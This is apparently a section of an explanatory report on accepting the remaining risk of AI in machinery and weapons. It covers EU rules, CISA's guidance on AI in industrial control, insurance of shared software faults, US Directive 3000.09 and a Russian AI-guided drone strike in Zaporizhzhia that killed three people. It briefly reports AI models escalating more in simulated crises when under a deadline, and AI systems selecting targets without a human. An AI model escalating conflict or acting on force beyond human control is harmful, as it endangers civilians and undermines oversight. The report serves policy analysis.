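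The Machinery Regulation's rules still start in January 2027, so they may apply for up to 18 months without the additional AI requirements. A truck's braking network will need to meet the general safety rules throughout, but detailed duties on matters such as training data may come later.

The amendment also clarifies which AI counts as a safety component. A network that brakes for people counts because its purpose is to prevent harm. A program that only optimises routes has no safety function, but could still count if its failure would endanger someone. Companies therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling such a program a productivity tool.

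Manufacturers also complained about a lack of technical standards. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) requested a delay to the cybersecurity requirements because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. The July amendment did not grant the delay.

### Industrial robots and control systems

The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, got a new edition in 2025, its first since 2011. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. The new edition adds clearer requirements for safety functions, covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people. It treats collaboration as a property of the application, because the same robot may be harmless carrying a sponge but dangerous carrying a knife.

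One method is to keep a minimum distance between the robot and any person. Suppose someone walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm about 0.3. The robot must therefore begin to stop when the gap is 1.1 metres, plus a margin for sensor error. An AI system can plan the arm's movements as long as a separate safety function enforces that distance. The safety function protects people if the AI system plans badly, but they are still at risk if a sensor fails to detect them.

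The main new guidance for operational technology, the control systems in plants and utilities, is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued it on 3 December with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

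CISA advises plants to send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network, so that an attacker who takes over the AI cannot use it to reach the valves. Owners should also set performance limits at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and include AI failures in their emergency plans. Manual control works as a fallback only if staff can still do it, so CISA recommends maintaining their skills and training them to check the AI's output against other sensors.

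The guidance is voluntary, and parts of it leave much to judgement. The AI-controlled distillation column in Japan adjusts its valves without a person approving each change, which the agencies discourage but do not forbid. Its fixed limits and separate shutdown system probably protect the plant better than an operator would by approving hundreds of small valve movements a day without examining them.

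### Liability and the incentive to prevent harm

Liability and insurance move the cost of an accident from the victim to someone else. If the company that pays can also prevent the accident, it has a reason to do so.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or runs online. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. A pickup driver injured by a defective truck could claim compensation from the truck's manufacturer, or from the developer of a defective software component, without proving that either was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects caused by later updates or learning that it controls. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if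 the claimant shows that one is likely.

The directive gives the mine less protection because it protects individuals and does not cover property used only for business. To recover the price of a wrecked truck, the mine has to rely on its contract with the supplier. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can restrict it. If courts accept that nobody could have found a rare shared fault in a neural network, the victims may have to bear the losses.

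Liability also gives too little incentive to prevent disasters that exceed a company's assets. Suppose a software supplier has $200 million and a shared fault could cause $1 billion of damage. The supplier can lose at most a fifth of that amount, so it has too little reason to pay for safeguards against the fault. Compulsory insurance could close this gap, but only if insurers are willing to sell it.

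### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

Suppose an insurer covers 100 mines, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. The expected claims are $10 million a year. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the losses are independent, then in more than 99.5% of years no more than four mines will have a loss, so about $40 million is enough. If all the mines use the same software and a single fault causes all the losses at once, the expected claims are the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion.

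Investors want a return on that capital, which at 6% a year adds about $24,000 to each mine's premium in the independent case and $600,000 in the shared one. Each mine's total premium rises from about $124,000 to $700,000, although no mine has become more dangerous. Adding more mines with the same software does not lower this premium, because each one also adds to the largest possible loss.

Insurers can respond by capping the total they will pay for one software fault, covering mines that use different suppliers, or excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Such an exclusion could apply to a claim about a language model that wrote the dispatch plan, but might not affect one about a truck's braking network. A mine should check how its policy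 defines AI before it relies on insurance for any of the remaining risk.

When insurers exclude AI accidents, a mine must pay for its own and so has more reason to prevent them, at least up to the point where it would go bankrupt. But it also loses an insurer that might have inspected its safeguards and charged less for good ones. An insurer that does offer cover could require staged updates and independent trips, and could charge less for a fleet split into ten groups. The split reduces the capital that the insurer has to hold, even though it does not lower the average harm, so the mine would have a financial reason to limit the harm on its worst day.

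## Accepting the remaining risk in armed forces

Defence officials have to accept or refuse the residual risk, but the tests industry uses are harder to apply to their decisions. A mining company can park its trucks until engineers find a fault, whereas an army under attack may have to keep using a faulty weapon, and the enemy may have caused the fault.

### What differs from industry

Opponents try to make weapons fail with jamming, decoys or false data, sometimes for political reasons. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the Pentagon in a June letter that an adversary could trigger a friendly-fire incident or civilian deaths to get the host country to restrict American access to its bases and airspace. A risk estimate based only on accidental failures would not include failures an opponent causes.

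Refusing to use a weapon can also lead to deaths. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that flying one small attack drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement. This is a good argument for starting trials early, as CSIS wants to do in American training exercises, but a much weaker one for fielding a weapon on less evidence.

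The people at risk in war have often not consented to it. Civilians living near the front may be unable to leave, whereas a miner can refuse a dangerous job. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point to the duty of due care in just war theory, which requires soldiers to accept more danger to make sure they hit the right target. Suppose an autonomous drone saved five soldiers per 1,000 missions but killed one more civilian. A comparison of average deaths would favour the drone, since four fewer people would die, but the duty of due care would count against using it.

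Finally, a mistaken attack can provoke retaliation. As a rough model, suppose each attack provokes r further attacks on average. If r is below 1, one mistake leads to

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

attacks in total, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If automation gives leaders less time to explain that an attack was a mistake, r may rise. Tests of the weapon alone cannot measure this.

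### How Directive 3000.09 defines a mistake

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Once activated, an *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* one engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not any tank of a given model.

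The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the previous version. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the uncertainty about what level is appropriate and who decides.

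The directive is meant to minimise *unintended engagements*. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 would count, but a deliberate attack on civilians would not, because the operators intended it. The law of war forbids such an attack, but a weapon with a very low rate of unintended engagements can still be used to carry it out.

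The directive also defines "minimising" in a special way, as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It explicitly rejects reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. This is looser than the ALARP test in British industry. The directive doesn't define an acceptable level or set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it gives one under secretary the job of overseeing work on those thresholds.

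### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Several kinds of weapon are exempt.

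| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile battery that can only recommend launches | No | An operator selects every target, so it is semi-autonomous. |
| A battery that fires by itself at missiles attacking a staffed base, with a crew able to stop it | No | The directive exempts supervised local defence against urgent or massed attacks. |
| A supervised system that protects deployed drones from attack | No | The directive exempts this kind of defence too. |
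| A device that jams enemy equipment by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds | Yes | It selects its own targets, and no exemption applies. |
| The same drone, approved earlier, with substantially different software or targets | Yes, again | The earlier approval no longer covers it. |

The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapon systems.

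The air-defence battery from the earlier examples would therefore need no senior review in either mode, although Patriot batteries doing similar work killed three friendly aircrew. It would still need testing and a legal review. The exemption also requires that the crew can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage" occur. If missiles arrive too fast for that, the battery doesn't qualify, even with a crew at the controls. Programmes have to document why they claim an exemption, and the best evidence would be a measurement of how quickly real crews stop a wrong launch.

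Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can act fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous by policy alone. Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside its approved category, but for these weapons that rule is the only barrier to fully autonomous use.

### What the reviewers check

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
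|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it. | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and procedures allow it. |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the limits its commander intends, or else stops or asks an operator. | No separate check |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use account for the risk to them. | No separate check |
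| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences. | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone monitors changes in inputs, surroundings and use. |
| Testing | The programme has a plan for realistic tests, including enemy action. | The tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly. |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review. | Lawyers have finished a full review. |

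The missing checks before fielding are a weakness because a weapon can change a lot during development. The directive's general testing rules cover the limits on time and area, and the legal review should cover harm to civilians, but neither guarantees that the three officials will consider these questions again. Fast reprogramming helps after a failure, but each new version makes earlier test results less relevant.

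In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

### What changed in 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a programme should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 rules. Gallego objected that the deadline left little time to analyse how the changes might endanger American troops and civilians in host countries. Annual review is a good idea in itself, since the previous version had been in force for over ten years.

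The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be the most useful part for estimating risk, provided it also records how often each weapon was used without incident.

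The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's independent test office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. Both were still drafts in the summer, and the Arms Control Association called the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain.

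On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if lawmakers don't pass legislation.

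The command's approved mission is to rapidly build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems while "winning the cost exchange". A single headquarters could make it easier to collect incident data and spot the same fault in several weapons. It could also make it harder to refuse a weapon independently if officers whose success depends on fielding drones quickly also judge whether the drones are safe. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Such an increase in spending could expose forces to the risks of these systems much faster than test results accumulate.

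### Britain's JSP 936 and the legal review of weapons

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main policy on military AI, JSP 936, in 2024. It covers AI across defence, including programs that only suggest targets or plan supply routes, while the American Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous functions, whether or not they use AI. JSP 936 requires the main parts of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for AI, which makes it easier to identify who accepted a risk. An advantage of the American directive is that officials outside the programme must approve the most autonomous weapons twice.

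Both countries also conduct legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol, including Britain, to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

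A weapon that passes legal review still needs a decision about risk. The review can establish that the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, but no treaty specifies how often it may confuse them. Whether the weapon is lawful also depends on where commanders use it. A drone that recognises tanks may be lawful in an empty desert but not in a town where it might mistake tractors for tanks. Lawyers therefore need to know the weapon's operating envelope and test results, and to review it again when either changes. Blanchard and colleagues note doubts about whether Article 36 is detailed enough to enforce rules on autonomous weapons.

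### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three people, including a 19-year-old student, near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. An experimental AI system had guided the drone in place of a human pilot. Kramer reported in The New York Times that the drone was navigating towards the station when it crashed into a wall and exploded.

Operators directed the drone towards a specific gas station, but its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the final target itself, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), a summary of the Times report. This account comes from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. The wreckage is better evidence of what the drone carried than of what its operators intended.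 Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted with no human in the loop, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

The strike would be hard to classify under Directive 3000.09 because the answer depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, an operator selected it and the software only guided the drone there, so the drone would be semi-autonomous and an American equivalent would not need senior review. If the target was a particular tank, the software selected it and the drone was autonomous, though the danger to people on the ground was the same.

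### The framework of Blanchard and colleagues

Blanchard and colleagues adapt a method that climate scientists use, which breaks risk into four factors.

| Factor | Meaning | In Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The source of harm, including the weapon's autonomy, target recognition and explosive | A drone carried explosives and relied on experimental software to find its target. |
| Exposure | The people and things within its reach | People were close to a gas station in a city. |
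| Vulnerability | Whatever makes them easy to harm | People in the open had little protection from shrapnel, and fuel can burn. |
| Response | Measures that reduce the harm | No pilot was guiding the drone, so nobody was in a position to steer it away from people. |

The factors can make each other worse. A drone without a pilot is more dangerous over a crowded street than over an empty field, because no pilot can turn it away. Blanchard and colleagues also include outside pressures, such as politicians who rush a weapon into use, and risks from regulation itself. For example, an overly strict rule could block a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians.

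The next step is to place each risk on a matrix. Blanchard and colleagues offer this one as an illustration.

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
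| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

They then adjust the likelihood for the *strength of knowledge* behind it, which depends on the data, the assumptions and how far experts agree. An unlikely event with weak evidence can get the same rating as an event with strong evidence one column to the right, where events are more likely. Suppose an analyst rates three deaths as "serious" and guesses that fewer than 20% of such flights kill bystanders. On the matrix, that risk is negligible. But the analyst doesn't know how many of these drones Russia has flown, so the evidence for that guess is weak, and moving one column to the right makes the risk high. This improves on an ordinary matrix because a developer can no longer get a good rating by failing to collect data.

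The columns are far too wide for weapons. A 19% chance of a major disaster and a one-in-a-million chance both count as low. The rating also depends on the period the analyst chooses. If each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a major disaster, the risk is low for one attack. Over a campaign of 10,000 independent attacks, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the risk is extreme. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of risk matrices and mention continuous scales as an alternative, which would separate a 19% chance from a one-in-a-million chance. The analyst would still have to state the number of attacks.

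The last step is to decide how much risk to accept, which Blanchard and colleagues call *risk appetite*. They propose to weigh the harm to a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, against the military benefit. One way to make this explicit is a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ).

In the formula, I is how badly the weapon interferes with the principle, C is how important the military benefit is in this case, and Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general weights of the two. A high result favours protecting the principle. With equal weights, an interference of 4 and a benefit of 2 give a result of 2, so the principle should prevail. If a general scores the benefit at 16, the result falls to 0.25 and the weapon should go ahead. People can use the formula to see where they disagree, but not to settle who is right, and Blanchard and colleagues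 decline to put numbers in it. They want armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to deliberate and set the risk appetite together.

A forum like that could help states that want common rules, but it would do little to protect the people of Zaporizhzhia if the attacker ignored it. The strike also shows the limits of treating unpredictability as the main problem with these weapons. If the drone had worked better, it would have hit the propane tanks and might have killed more people. Greater accuracy protects civilians only if the operators choose a lawful target and strike when few people are nearby.

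### Advice on targets and on going to war

Software that advises commanders can cause many wrong attacks without controlling any weapon. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, 30 of them wrong, and officers catch half the errors. The force then attacks 15 wrong targets, and every missile hits its aim point. Every missile is semi-autonomous because an officer approved its target, so none needs a senior review.

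CSIS would therefore extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that can select and engage targets through other systems. This would close part of the gap, but a program that only recommends targets would stay outside the definition as long as an officer approves each target. The House committee's bill would go further by extending Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change." Requiring three senior officials to approve every planning tool would be impractical, so it would make more sense to review only tools that can influence many attacks at once.

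Advice on whether to go to war at all is even harder to check, because real cases are so rare. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real surprise attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and a real attack comes on one day in 100,000. The probability that an alarm is real is

0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%.

If a second system with the same accuracy and independent errors agreed with the first, the chance that an alarm is real would rise to about 91%. If the second system repeats just one in ten of the first one's false alarms, that chance is only about 9%. Leaders who ask two AI systems for advice could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation. In simulated crises, some models also escalate more under a deadline, when leaders have the least time to question them.

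The Senate committee's draft would ban autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill, it would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Even under a complete ban on AI in launch decisions, a president might act on a warning produced by AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposes safeguards for military decision aids that include a clearly limited scope for each tool and thorough training for its users. The limited scope is particularly valuable because a tool tested on tracking ships should not be used to estimate whether a rival government intends to attack.

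### Could the discipline of SUBSAFE transfer?

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is the best example of a military organisation greatly reducing a deadly risk. At the rate before 1963, the Navy would have lost about 17 submarines outside combat in the next 50 years, but it lost only one, the *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Luck can't plausibly explain such a large drop, though better submarine designs may account for part of it.

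SUBSAFE works partly because its scope is narrow. It covers keeping water out of the hull and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in, while other programmes handle other risks. For everything within that scope, builders need objective evidence, such as a measurement or a test record, that the part and the work meet the requirements. The people who manage the submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement unless a separate technical authority agrees. Auditors check the work independently, and anyone who repairs a certified system has to re-establish the evidence that it meets the requirements.

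Armed forces could copy several of these rules for autonomous weapons without having to predict everything a neural network might do. They could choose a few functions that must not fail, such as the device that blocks launches outside an approved area, and require proof only for those. They could also give a technical authority the power to refuse, and treat each software update as work on a certified system.

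The kind of safety evidence used for submarines is harder to get for AI. Inspectors can X-ray a weld, but they have no equivalent test for a classifier. Enemies will also look for inputs that fool the classifier, whereas seawater does not adapt to a hull's weaknesses. Scharre warns that the safety culture may not spread beyond a small force. A disposable drone may also be too cheap to justify the paperwork, although thousands of drones with one shared fault could do more harm than a single submarine.

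The greatest obstacle in the United States may be the present emphasis on speed. SUBSAFE depends on officials who can delay a submarine without losing their jobs. A smaller test office, more waivers and a command that has to be ready within a year make delay harder. SUBSAFE's methods could transfer to a few critical safeguards, but only if someone outside the programme has the authority to refuse approval.

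### The dispute over binding limits

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a review conference in November 2026 was due to consider the results. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new agreement.

Supporters of a treaty argue that voluntary rules do not bind the states most likely to take risks, and that competition pushes the others to lower their standards. Blanchard and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently "understand, predict and explain". They agree that predictability is important but object that it comes in degrees, so a treaty would need a way to decide how much is enough.

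States that oppose new binding limits, including the United States and Russia, argue that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. A ban could also prevent the use of weapons that would harm fewer civilians, and it would be hard to verify because a software update can turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one. Verification is a serious problem, but less so for limits that outside observers can check, such as a ban on using these weapons in cities. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not specify an acceptable error rate, so relying on it alone lets each state decide how much risk to impose on another country's civilians.
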